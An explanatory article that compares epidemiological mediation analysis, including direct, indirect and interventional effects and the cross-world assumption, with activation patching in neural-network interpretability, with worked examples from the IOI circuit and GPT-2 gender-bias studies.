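Epidemiologists use mediation analysis to split the effect of an exposure, such as smoking, on an outcome into two parts. The indirect effect runs through an intermediate variable, such as high blood pressure, called the mediator, and the direct effect is the rest. In a neural network, the choice of input corresponds to the exposure, a hidden unit to the mediator, and the output score to the outcome. Epidemiologists had to define these effects with particular care because they cannot observe the same person both as a smoker and as a non-smoker.

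In an invented population, A is 1 for smokers, M is 1 for people with high blood pressure, and Y is 1 for people who have a heart attack.

| | Share with high blood pressure | Risk with normal pressure (M = 0) | Risk with high pressure (M = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers (A = 0) | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Smokers (A = 1) | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

High blood pressure is more common among smokers, and it adds 0.20 to a smoker's risk but only 0.05 to a non-smoker's. This difference in added risk is an interaction between exposure and mediator. The overall risk is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06 for non-smokers and 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.22 for smokers. If the groups are otherwise alike, the total effect of smoking is 0.22 − 0.06 = 0.16.

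### Baron and Kenny's regressions

The traditional method, which the psychologists Reuben Baron and David Kenny set out in 1986, uses three linear regressions. Without error terms and other measured variables, they are

Y = i₁ + tA

M = i₂ + sA

Y = i₃ + dA + bM

Here t is the total effect, s is the effect of the exposure on the mediator, d is the direct effect, and b is the effect of the mediator with the exposure held fixed. Baron and Kenny used a sequence of significance tests to decide whether mediation was present. Later researchers also estimated the size of the mediated effect, either as s × b or as t − d, which are equal in linear regression.

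The third equation has only one b, so it assumes the mediator has the same effect in everyone. In the smoking example the mediator has two different effects, 0.05 and 0.20, and the regression returns a weighted average of them. In a large study with equal numbers of smokers and non-smokers, b is 0.14 and the indirect effect is 0.4 × 0.14 = 0.056. If nine in ten participants smoke, b rises to about 0.19 and the indirect effect to 0.076. The estimate changes with the mix of participants, even though smoking does the same harm in both studies.

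The method also has trouble with outcomes that need a non-linear regression. With logistic regression, for example, s × b and t − d generally differ. The method still remained the usual choice for a long time. Rijnhart, Lamp and colleagues (2021), in *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research*, reviewed 174 studies from 2015 to 2019 and found that 123 used traditional methods. Most did not check for an interaction between exposure and mediator.

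Randomising the exposure does not solve these problems. Hilkens, Hammerton and colleagues (2024), in *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects*, reanalysed a trial that assigned 130 people with Parkinson's disease to aerobic exercise or a non-aerobic programme. After six months, the aerobic group scored 3.8 points better on a scale of motor symptoms. The traditional method attributed 31% of this benefit to improved fitness, but the trial did not randomise fitness. Perhaps people with milder disease gained more fitness and would have kept better motor function anyway. According to Columbia Public Health's *Causal Mediation*, researchers often ignore the assumption that nothing like this happens. Hilkens and colleagues acknowledge that it may not hold in their trial.

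### Nested counterfactuals

In 1992 the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland defined direct and indirect effects without reference to any regression model. Pearl developed the idea further in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001). Both approaches compare outcomes under different hypothetical conditions. M(a) is the value the mediator would have if the exposure were a, and Y(a, m) is the outcome if the exposure were a and the mediator were m. The nested counterfactual Y(a, M(a′)) is the outcome if the exposure were a but the mediator had the value it would have under exposure a′. If the exposure is smoking and the mediator is blood pressure, Y(1, M(0)) is the outcome for someone who smokes but has the blood pressure they would have had as a non-smoker.

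The controlled direct effect is the effect of changing the exposure while holding the mediator at the same value, m, for everyone. It is the average of Y(1, m) − Y(0, m), so there is one such effect for each value of m. In the smoking example, it is 0.05 if everyone has normal blood pressure and 0.20 if everyone has high blood pressure. The second value is larger than the total effect of 0.16.

The natural direct effect instead leaves each person's mediator at the value it would have without the exposure. Pearl illustrates the difference with a drug that causes headaches, for which patients take aspirin. Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when on the drug, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero because this patient takes no aspirin without the drug, but the controlled direct effect at a fixed dose of aspirin is not zero. A doctor deciding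 whether all patients should take aspirin needs the controlled effect, while a manufacturer needs the natural effect to predict whether a version of the drug that caused no headaches would still work.

Robins and Greenland distinguished pure and total versions of both the direct and the indirect effect. The averages in the table combine one group's risks with the other group's blood pressures. The average of Y(1, M(0)) is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.14, and the average of Y(0, M(1)) is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.08.

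| Effect | Definition | Smoking example |
|---|---|---|
| Pure direct effect (PDE) | Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 0.14 − 0.06 = 0.08 |
| Total indirect effect (TIE) | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) | 0.22 − 0.14 = 0.08 |
| Total direct effect (TDE) | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(1)) | 0.22 − 0.08 = 0.14 |
| Pure indirect effect (PIE) | Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 0.08 − 0.06 = 0.02 |

The total effect of 0.16 equals both PDE + TIE and TDE + PIE. Half of it runs through blood pressure according to the first split, but only an eighth according to the second. Both figures are correct, because the TIE is how far smokers' risk would fall if their blood pressure were what it would be without smoking, while the PIE is how far non-smokers' risk would rise if they acquired smokers' blood pressure.

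The term "natural indirect effect" (NIE) can mean either the PIE or the TIE. Pearl keeps the exposure at its reference value and changes the mediator, so his NIE is the PIE. Epidemiologists who follow Tyler VanderWeele usually mean the TIE. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* (Gao, Li and Luo, 2022), for example, defines the NIE with the exposure at its treatment value. In the smoking example, the same data would give an NIE of 0.02 under Pearl's definition and 0.08 under the other. The labels also depend on which condition is the reference. If smoking were the reference and quitting the exposure, Pearl's NIE would be −0.08, which is the original TIE with its sign reversed. Rijnhart and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by writing "pure" or "total" before the name of every natural effect.

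There is no controlled indirect effect, because researchers can block an indirect path by fixing the mediator but have no variable to fix on the direct path. As noted in *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (Didelez, Dawid and Geneletti, 2006), subtracting the controlled direct effect from the total effect does not give an indirect effect either. Suppose that smoking had no influence on blood pressure and that 20% of people in both groups had high pressure. The total effect would be 0.08 and the controlled direct effect at normal pressure would be 0.05. The remaining 0.03 could not be an indirect effect, because none of smoking's effect would pass through blood pressure.

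### The four-way decomposition

VanderWeele's four-way decomposition, published in 2014, separates the part of the effect that causes this difficulty. It starts from the additive interaction

I = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 1) + Y(0, 0)

which is how much more smoking and high blood pressure do together than the sum of what each does alone. Here it is 0.30 − 0.10 − 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. For a yes-or-no exposure and mediator, the four components are as follows.

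| Component | Due to | Formula | Smoking example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect (CDE) | neither mediation nor interaction | Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0) | 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05 |
| Reference interaction | interaction only | I × M(0) | 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 |
| Mediated interaction (INT) | mediation and interaction | I × (M(1) − M(0)) | 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.06 |
| Pure indirect effect (PIE) | mediation only | (Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)) × (M(1) − M(0)) | 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 |

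These add up to the total effect of 0.16. The reference interaction comes from people who would have high blood pressure even if they did not smoke, and for whom smoking makes it more dangerous. The mediated interaction (INT) arises when smoking both raises blood pressure and makes the raised pressure more harmful. Since TIE = PIE + INT, the two-way splits give different shares for the effect through blood pressure, because one includes INT in the indirect effect and the other includes it in the direct effect.

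Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) give medical examples of mediated interaction and pure mediation in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*. Acid reflux damages the gullet, and the damage can lead to cancer. This is mediated interaction because the damage heals if the reflux stops, so it leads to cancer only while the reflux continues. High doses of radiation can permanently damage the testes or ovaries and cause infertility long after the exposure has ended, which is pure mediation. The paper simplifies both diseases, and in practice the two kinds of effect often occur together.

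Hilkens and colleagues describe three percentages that researchers can compute from the components. In the smoking example, 50% of the effect involves mediation (INT and PIE), 56% involves interaction (both interaction terms), and 69% would disappear if everyone had normal blood pressure (everything except the CDE). The percentages add up to more than 100% because some components are included in more than one.

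The CDE and the reference interaction also depend on the value at which the researcher fixes the mediator. If high blood pressure is the reference level instead of normal pressure, the CDE becomes 0.20 and the reference interaction −0.12. INT and PIE stay at 0.06 and 0.02.

The decomposition also applies to the two small networks. The input x is the exposure, M is the mediator, and B is the direct path.

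| Component | Product network | Redundant network |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect, M fixed at 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reference interaction | 0 | 0 |
| Mediated interaction (INT) | 6 | −1 |
| Pure indirect effect (PIE) | 2 | 1 |
| Total effect | 9 | 1 |

M's PIE and TIE are 2 and 8 in the product network, and 1 and 0 in the redundant one. The interaction is negative in the redundant network because M and B can each produce the full output, so their joint effect is less than the sum of their separate effects. Percentages mean little in that network because the direct and indirect effects would each account for 100% of the output, and the interaction for −100%. M's relevance scores under both LRP and conductance, 5 and 0.5 in the two networks, are halfway between PIE and TIE because both methods divide the interaction equally between M and B.

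### What the data must satisfy

These definitions refer to outcomes that nobody observes, such as the health a smoker would have if their blood pressure were what it would have been had they not smoked. Identification means showing that the data and stated assumptions determine the average effect. Epidemiologists usually make six assumptions to identify natural effects.

1. Consistency: a smoker with high blood pressure has the outcome Y(1, 1). This can fail if one person's exposure affects another person's outcome, as happens with vaccination.
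2. Positivity: among people with the same measured background, every relevant combination of exposure and mediator has some chance of occurring.
3. No unmeasured variable influences both the exposure and the outcome.
4. No unmeasured variable influences both the mediator and the outcome.
5. No unmeasured variable influences both the exposure and the mediator.
6. The exposure does not affect any variable that influences both the mediator and the outcome, even if researchers have measured that variable.

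With these assumptions, the average of Y(a, M(a′)) follows from a formula that Pearl derived. Among people with the same measured background, it is

Σₘ E[Y | A = a, M = m] × P(M = m | A = a′)

or the average outcome at each mediator value under exposure a, weighted by how common that value is under exposure a′. The calculations of 0.14 and 0.08 above are examples. Averaging over the different backgrounds then gives the result for the whole population.

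Simpler effects require fewer assumptions. Besides consistency and positivity, the total effect requires only the third assumption, and the controlled direct effect requires only the third and fourth. Randomising the exposure guarantees the third and fifth assumptions but not the fourth or sixth.

Positivity is the one assumption that researchers can check directly in their data. Nguyen, Schmid and colleagues (2022), in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis*, point out that researchers often require more positivity than necessary. If every smoker had high blood pressure, there would be no data on the risk for smokers with normal blood pressure, so researchers could not estimate Y(1, M(0)) or, therefore, the TIE. They could still estimate Y(0, M(1)), and therefore the PIE, as long as some non-smokers had high blood pressure.

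The sixth assumption often fails when time passes between exposure and mediator. Nguyen and colleagues use the fictional example of a programme for people with bipolar disorder and a chronic illness. Participants first learn to manage their symptoms, and a case manager then helps them use medical services. Suppose researchers want to know how much the programme improves quality of life through better use of services. Managing symptoms well makes it easier to use services and also improves quality of life directly. Because the programme affects symptom management, measuring symptom management does not make the natural effects identifiable.

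### The cross-world condition

The mediation formula requires Y(a, m) to be independent of M(a′) among people with the same measured background. In the smoking example, knowing what one such person's blood pressure would be if they didn't smoke must not help predict their risk if they smoked and their blood pressure were set to a given value. Epidemiologists call this cross-world independence because the two quantities belong to different hypothetical worlds.

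No trial can check this assumption. A researcher learns M(0) only for people who do not smoke and Y(1, m) only for people who do, and so never observes both in the same person. Randomising the mediator too would show the average of Y(1, m), but not whether people with a high Y(1, m) would also have had high blood pressure without smoking. Giving the same person both exposures in turn does not solve the problem in general, because the first exposure may have changed them.

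The condition can fail even when the observable data show no sign of a problem. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, describe two hypothetical studies of ivermectin, a drug against river blindness. In a trial, participants receive the drug at random, and a clinic treats a harmful immune reaction that the drug sometimes causes in the eye. Outside the trial, people decide for themselves whether to buy the drug, and have no clinic. Being in the trial is the exposure, taking ivermectin is the mediator, and poor vision is the outcome.

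People also differ in how willing they are to accept medical care. Outside the trial, willingness influences who takes the drug, but it cannot otherwise affect vision because there is no clinic. In the trial, willingness affects vision by influencing who accepts treatment at the clinic, but it does not influence who takes the drug. Nothing distorts the relationship between drug and vision within either group, so researchers can estimate the controlled direct effect. But M(0), whether a person would buy the drug outside the trial, and Y(1, m), their vision in the trial, both depend on willingness. The cross-world condition therefore fails, and the mediation formula can give the wrong answer.

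In the smoking example, suppose that researchers know every average in the first table but assume nothing about how M(0) and Y(1, m) are related. The average of Y(1, M(0)) could then be anything from 0 to 0.30. It is 0 if everyone would be safe as a smoker with the blood pressure they would have had without smoking. The PDE could therefore lie anywhere between −0.06 and 0.24, and the TIE anywhere between −0.08 and 0.22, so the data would not show whether smoking's effect through blood pressure is harmful or protective. Reporting such bounds is an honest alternative to giving a single estimate. Nabi and Benkeser (2026), in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, note that the bounds can be wide, though further assumptions may narrow them, such as that the exposure never lowers anyone's mediator.

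According to *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018), the assumption of cross-world independence roughly divides the field into sceptics and advocates. Advocates work with Pearl's causal model, in which an equation determines each variable from its causes and a random term. The random terms are independent of one another, which implies cross-world independence. Sceptics prefer a model that Robins introduced in 1986, which makes assumptions about what happens within one hypothetical world but none about relationships between worlds. They object mainly that no experiment can enforce or refute cross-world independence.

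Pearl replies that people can judge such assumptions if they express them as claims about which causes are missing from a diagram. He also argues that natural effects answer practical questions. In 1996, for example, a US court hearing a hiring discrimination case said the central question was whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race, sex or age and all else had been the same. Pearl reads this as a question about the natural direct effect, with qualifications as the mediator.

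The sceptics have the stronger case on evidence, because a larger study would not narrow the range from −0.06 to 0.24. Pearl has shown that the quantity is worth knowing, but that does not make the assumption true. The objection is weaker for a neural network, because a researcher can run the same model on both inputs and copy the mediator's value from one run to the other.

### Recanting witnesses

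Another problem arises when one mediator affects another. Gao and colleagues study the effect of alcohol on blood pressure through body mass index (BMI) and GGT, a liver enzyme. BMI affects both GGT and blood pressure. Isolating the effect along the path from alcohol through BMI and GGT to blood pressure requires BMI to have two values at once for the same person. GGT must depend on the BMI the person would have as a drinker, while blood pressure must depend directly on the BMI they would have as a non-drinker.

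Chen Avin, Ilya Shpitser and Pearl showed in 2005 that data cannot identify such an effect in general, and they called a variable in this position a recanting witness. The name compares the variable to a witness who gives one account along one path and a contradictory account along another. Their result holds even in Pearl's model with independent random terms and no unmeasured common causes. Pearl had found an example in 2001 but left open which paths have identifiable effects.

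The sixth assumption above rules out the same structure. In the bipolar programme, symptom management affects both the use of services and quality of life. For Y(1, M(0)), symptom management would have to be at its level without the programme when it determines the use of services, and at its level with the programme when it determines quality of life.

Researchers can avoid the conflict by treating the two variables as a single joint mediator, or by measuring the effects of larger bundles of paths. Nguyen and colleagues describe splitting the programme's effect into a direct part, a part through symptom management by any route, and a part through the use of services but not symptom management. Defining each part requires only one value of symptom management at a time. However, researchers then cannot separate the path through both variables from the other consequences of better symptom management.

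### Interventional effects

Because the problem comes from each person's own M(a′), some epidemiologists replace that value with a random draw. Didelez and colleagues proposed an early version in 2006. An interventional indirect effect holds the exposure fixed and compares outcomes when the mediator is drawn from its distribution among exposed people with outcomes when it is drawn from its distribution among unexposed people. The draw often depends on measured characteristics such as age, but not on what would have happened to that person.

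This removes the cross-world assumption, because a researcher could carry out both assignments in a trial. Researchers can also estimate interventional effects when the exposure affects a common cause of the mediator and outcome, if they have measured that cause. In the bipolar programme, they could estimate the interventional effects of using services but not the natural effects. When no such common cause exists, the two kinds of effect have the same formula, so the smoking example again gives 0.08 and 0.02.

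An interventional effect measures what would happen if a policy changed the distribution of the mediator in a population, not how the exposure works within each person. Suppose that in half the population the exposure switches the mediator M from 0 to 1, but M has no influence on the outcome. In the other half, the outcome equals M, but the exposure leaves M at 0. The exposure therefore has no indirect effect on anyone through M. However, if researchers cannot tell the halves apart and draw each person's M from its distribution across all exposed people, half of the second group receives M = 1, and the interventional indirect effect is 0.25.

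Nguyen and colleagues therefore warn against switching to interventional effects just because the data do not identify natural ones. Nabi and Benkeser also object that, in practice, doctors rarely assign a mediator at random from a chosen distribution. The critics are right that interventional effects do not measure mechanism without further assumptions, but these effects may still be the most useful quantity for someone planning a programme that would shift the mediator across a whole population.

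### Separable effects

In 2010, Robins and Thomas Richardson instead divided the exposure into components that act along different paths, and asked what would happen if people received one component without the other. Suppose, for illustration, that nicotine harms the heart only by raising blood pressure, and that everything else in cigarette smoke harms it without changing blood pressure. Someone who smoked nicotine-free cigarettes would then have only the direct effect. In the smoking example, the mediation formula predicts a heart attack risk of 0.14 for such a person.

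A trial of nicotine-free cigarettes could test that prediction. The main attraction of the approach is that it replaces a comparison between incompatible worlds with an experiment someone could run. Researchers also do not need to intervene on blood pressure itself, which is useful because different ways of changing it might have different effects. Under the right conditions, the formula is the same as for natural effects, so Robins and colleagues get the same number but change what it means and what could refute it.

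Pearl's example of a drug that no longer causes headaches helped to inspire this idea. He had considered adding such changes to the causal model as extra variables, but he thought this was unnatural and presented natural effects as a way to avoid it. Robins and colleagues consider adding them an advantage, because researchers must then say which modified exposure they have in mind. If they cannot name one, it is unclear what practical use the estimate would have.

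The weakness is that the exposure may not divide credibly into components. Nabi and Benkeser find such a division reasonable for some vaccines, where one ingredient produces immunity and another causes side effects, but more doubtful elsewhere. Current data also contain only people who received both components or neither. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (2020) points out that an unmeasured common cause of mediator and outcome still prevents researchers from estimating separable effects from such data. If the exposure affects a common cause, the components may no longer isolate the path through the mediator. The paper concludes that no approach is best in every case.

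*On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (2022) finds that interventional effects regain the properties expected of an indirect effect if the exposure has separable components, as separable effects require. This supports interpreting them as indirect effects only where dividing the exposure into such components is credible.

The choice between effects can change a medical conclusion. Kawahara, McGrath and Young (2026), in *Illustrating Implications of Misaligned Causal Questions and Statistics*, study a trial of oestrogen for men with prostate cancer. Some men died of heart disease before they could die of cancer. If oestrogen caused some of those deaths, it could appear to protect against cancer death merely because fewer men lived long enough to die of cancer. The usual statistical method estimates, at best, a controlled direct effect, which is the effect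 oestrogen would have on cancer death if men could die of nothing else. A separable direct effect is instead the effect of a modified oestrogen treatment that would still act on the cancer but not on the heart. The paper shows that the two effects can differ in size and even in sign, so a precise estimate of one may be a poor estimate of the other.

Nabi and Benkeser propose another way to express natural effects without combining incompatible worlds. Their method requires a marker, fixed before the exposure, that shows what a person's mediator would be under one exposure level. In a vaccine trial, the marker would identify the people who would become infected without the vaccine. The natural direct effect is then an average of two controlled direct effects, one with infection for people who have the marker and one without infection for people who lack it. If researchers could observe the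 marker, they could test parts of the assumption. For example, a single infection in someone without the marker would refute the claim that only people with it can become infected. Nabi and Benkeser do not claim that such markers are plausible in most settings, and a marker that predicted every infection would be hard to find.

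## Activation patching as mediation analysis

In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on one input, sets a unit to the value it took on another input, lets the later layers recompute, and reads off the output score. In terms of mediation analysis, the input is the exposure, the unit is the mediator and the output score is the outcome. One extra forward pass is enough to compute this score, whereas an epidemiologist can never observe the equivalent quantity in a person, such as the heart attack risk of a smoker who has the blood pressure they would have had as a non-smoker.

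### Three forward passes

Let 1 stand for the clean input and 0 for the contrast input. Y(0, M(1)) is then the score on the contrast input when unit M has its clean value. Denoising takes three passes:

1. Run the model on the clean input and save M(1).
2. Run it on the contrast input and record the score, Y(0, M(0)).
3. Run it on the contrast input again, overwrite M with the saved value, and record Y(0, M(1)).

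Subtracting Y(0, M(0)) from Y(0, M(1)) gives the PIE. Noising swaps the two inputs. The researcher saves M(0) from the contrast run, records the clean score Y(1, M(1)), and runs the clean input again with M set to M(0). The drop in the score, Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)), is the TIE. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove both results for transformers and note that most current work uses noising. They follow VanderWeele in calling the TIE the NIE.

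The table gives the values for the two small networks.

| Run | Product network: M, B, Y | Redundant network: M, B, Y |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2, 1, 9 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Contrast | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Contrast with M denoised | 2, 0, 2 | 1, 0, 1 |
| Clean with M noised | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |

In the product network, denoising M raises the score from 0 to 2, so the PIE is 2. Noising M lowers the score from 9 to 1, so the TIE is 8. In the redundant network, denoising M raises the score from 0 to 1 and noising it leaves the score at 1, so the PIE is 1 and the TIE is 0. The PIE and TIE differ because M's effect depends on what B contributes.

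Heimersheim and Nanda describe denoising as a test of whether a unit is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising as a test of whether the unit is necessary to maintain it. In the redundant network, M is sufficient but not necessary. In the product network, most of the score depends on M, but restoring M alone recovers only 2 of the 9 points.

A large PIE for a late unit can be misleading, because the unit's clean value already reflects everything the clean run computed before it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. If the contrast prompt consists of random words, denoising the neuron restores the answer completely, but denoising the head alone does nothing, since the word "Peace" is still missing. Noising,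 by contrast, shows that the head, the neuron and both words all matter.

Researchers can save every activation during the two ordinary runs, so patching each unit takes only one more forward pass in each direction. Scoring all 144 heads of GPT-2 small in both directions takes 290 forward passes for one pair of prompts.

### Gender bias and factual recall

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied this framework to gender bias in GPT-2. For prompts such as "The nurse said that", their output score was the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". The exposure was replacing the occupation with a word for the less stereotypical gender, here "man". The ratio was 0.14 with "nurse" (3.1% against 22.4%) and 13.1 with "man" (31.5% against 2.4%). They measured effects as proportional changes, so the total effect was 13.1/0.14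 − 1, or about 93.

To measure the indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set a unit to the value it had when the prompt said "man". This is Pearl's natural indirect effect, also called the pure indirect effect (PIE), with the unedited prompt as the reference. Researchers who treat the nurse prompt as the clean input would call the same experiment noising. Anyone comparing results across papers therefore has to check which input the model was processing during the patch.

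To study attention heads, Vig and colleagues used longer prompts, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", changed "she" to "he", and compared the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming". In GPT-2 small, patching the attention weights of only 10 heads had as much effect as patching all 144, and the first six heads their search selected were all in layers 4 and 5. For neurons, the largest effects were in the word embeddings and the first layer. On the same kind of prompt, the total effect was 0.25 in the trained model and 0.07 in a copy with random weights, so most of the bias evidently came from training.

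In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used a form of denoising called causal tracing to look for the parts of GPT models that recall facts, such as which city a landmark is in. Instead of writing a contrast prompt, they added random noise to the embeddings of the clean prompt, then restored clean activations to see which ones brought the right answer back. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, researchers have used noise corruption less in recent years, partly because it is sensitive to the amount of noise. At slightly lower levels than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still find the right answer. Noise also gives the researcher less control than a matched prompt. Meng and colleagues also edited facts in the model, but whether tracing shows where to edit is a separate question.

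### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Researchers without a matched input often ablate the unit, which means setting it to a more generic value. Zero ablation sets it to 0. In the two small networks this gives the same result as noising, but only because M is 0 in the contrast run. In a real model, a unit may never be close to zero, and later layers may rely on its average value as a constant term. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, considers zero ablation unprincipled in general but makes an exception for units whose default value is zero, such as SAE latents.

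Mean ablation sets the unit to its average over a set of reference prompts. This removes the information that varies between those prompts and keeps what they have in common, so the choice of prompts determines what the experiment tests. The average may also be a value the unit never takes. Mueller repeats an example from Neel Nanda in which the joint values of two neurons always lie on a circle. Their average is the centre of the circle, which no input produces. For the same reason, Vaidyanathan and colleagues say that mean ablation defines no PIE or interaction term.

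Resample ablation takes the unit's value from another real input. If that input is the matched contrast prompt, resample ablation is the same as noising. If the researcher averages over many randomly chosen inputs, the result resembles an interventional effect in epidemiology, where the mediator is set to a random draw from a distribution.

Resampling and mean ablation can give different results even when they use the same reference prompts. Suppose the score is Y = min(1, M), and M is 0 on half of the reference prompts and 2 on the other half. Resampling gives a score of 0 half the time and 1 the other half, for an average of 0.5. Mean ablation sets M to its mean of 1, so the score is 1.

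### The indirect object identification circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tries to explain how GPT-2 small performs one grammatical task, indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". The output score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the score averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

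A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any name that appears twice, and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads, in seven groups, that together roughly follow this procedure.

| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token, induction and previous token heads (three groups) | 9 | detect that "John" has occurred before |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | reduce the name movers' attention to "John", the subject |
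| Name movers | 3 | attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | attend to names but lower their logits |
| Backup name movers | 8 | copy "Mary" if the name movers are out of action |

The contrast prompts replaced the original names with three unrelated ones, which kept the grammar but left no right answer. Wang and colleagues also used these prompts as the reference for mean ablation. Every original sentence repeats a name, so an average over the originals would have preserved the information that some name occurs twice. They averaged within each template so that each position always had the same grammatical role.

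Ordinary patching changes everything downstream of a head, so it can't show whether the head affects the output directly or through other heads. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate these effects. The model runs on the clean prompt, but the head's value from the contrast prompt is passed to one chosen recipient through the residual stream and the MLPs. The other heads between the two keep their clean values, and the layers after the recipient recompute as usual.

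Suppose head Q copies head P and the score is P + Q, with both heads at 1 in the clean run and 0 in the contrast run. Ordinary noising of P lowers the score from 2 to 0, because Q changes too. Patching only the direct path from P to the score lowers it to 1, because the score receives P's contrast value while Q receives P's clean value. P is like BMI, the recanting witness in the alcohol study, where the same person would have needed two values of BMI at once. No study of people could arrange that, but a program can easily send one value of P to the score and another to Q.

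Wang and colleagues worked backward from the logits. They first patched paths to the logits and found three name mover heads, which raised the score, and two heads that lowered it. They then patched paths to the name movers' queries, the vectors that determine where a head attends, and found the S-inhibition heads.

They supported these results with other kinds of evidence. The name movers gave the indirect object an average attention weight of 0.59. When the researchers simulated a name mover attending to a single name, that name was among its top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The backup heads took on their role only after the researchers knocked out the name movers.

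The paper evaluates the circuit on three criteria. A faithful circuit performs the task as well as the whole model, a complete one contains everything the model uses for the task, and a minimal one contains nothing irrelevant. The circuit did better than a simpler alternative but failed the most demanding tests.

Mueller warns that effects don't necessarily carry over from one link of such a circuit to the next. For example, a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, one head can affect a later head, and the later head can affect the output, even though the first head has no effect on the output. Researchers therefore have to test the end-to-end effect as well as each link.

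### What full access settles

Patching computes an effect instead of estimating it from data, which takes care of most of the assumptions that epidemiologists need.

| Assumption in epidemiology | Situation in a neural network |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Giving a unit the value it already has changes nothing, and one run cannot affect another. |
| Positivity | The researcher can combine any input with any value of the unit. |
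| No unmeasured cause of the exposure and the outcome, or of the exposure and the mediator | The researcher chooses the input. |
| No unmeasured cause of the mediator and the outcome | The researcher sets the unit's value. |
| The exposure affects no common cause of mediator and outcome | Earlier layers are common causes of this kind, but the researcher can take the unit's value from one run and everything else from the other. |
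| Cross-world independence | The researcher computes Y(1, M(0)) directly. |

In the smoking example, the average of Y(1, M(0)) could be anything from 0 to 0.30 unless researchers assumed cross-world independence. In the product network it is 1, which anyone can check by running the network. The value can also be computed for a single prompt because, as Vig and colleagues point out, a model can process the same sentence under any intervention. Epidemiologists usually have to settle for averages over many people.

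### What researchers still have to assume

A patching result is exact for the prompts, unit, replacement value and score that produced it. Researchers usually want to make broader claims, for example that a head detects repeated names, and these require further assumptions.

The contrast input has to isolate the property being studied. Replacing "nurse" with "man" makes the gender explicit, but it also removes the occupation, so a unit that represents occupations could show an effect too. In the IOI task, the choice of contrast determines which heads seem important. With three unrelated names as the contrast, one induction head in layer 5 ranks second among all 144 heads under noising. Vaidyanathan and colleagues find that all four induction heads fall out of the top 26 if the contrast only swaps the two names. The original and contrast prompts then both contain a repeated name, so patching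 heads that detect repetition has less effect.

The output score has to capture the behaviour being studied. Vig and colleagues also studied the probability of "they" as a gender-neutral alternative, but couldn't separate the singular "they" from the plural, so part of that score may have nothing to do with gender. In the IOI task, according to Heimersheim and Nanda, a circuit can seem to recover all of the model's performance when it includes only half of the helpful heads and none of the harmful, or "negative", ones. One proposed remedy is to compare the model's whole output distribution before and after the patch. This penalises changes in either direction, but it also picks up changes irrelevant to the task.

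Researchers also have to divide the model into the right units. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs out of their circuit. Knocking out any one MLP after the first layer barely hurt performance, but knocking out all of them made the model unable to perform the task, so the 26 heads cannot be the whole explanation. Single-unit tests miss units that can replace each other. In the redundant network, noising M or B alone has no effect, while noising both lowers the score from 1 to 0. Mueller and colleagues note that testing every combination is impractical, since n neurons have 2ⁿ subsets. Patching the whole residual stream would avoid the problem, but such a large unit is hard to interpret.

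The tested prompts have to represent the prompts the claim covers. All the IOI sentences come from 15 templates, use single-token names, and describe one person giving something to another. Heimersheim and Nanda limit patching conclusions to the kind of prompts tested. Mueller recommends more varied prompts and further tests on held-out prompts that differ in controlled ways.

### Patched states the model never reaches

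Claims about how a model normally works also assume that the model could reach the patched state without intervention. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this assumption can fail when a researcher patches only part of a vector. Suppose that a model's natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but patching the second coordinate of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. The paper proves that, with enough patches, this happens for regions of almost any shape, except a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes.

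Grant and colleagues also found such shifts with three methods that researchers use on real language models. One adds to an activation the average difference in activations between two classes of input, and another replaces activations with SAE reconstructions. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns which directions carry a hypothesised variable and swaps their values between inputs. All three produced activations that differed from natural ones more than natural ones differed from each other. The experiments did not include ordinary patches of a whole vector, which insert a value that the unit does take on some input, though perhaps never in combination with the other activations in the patched run.

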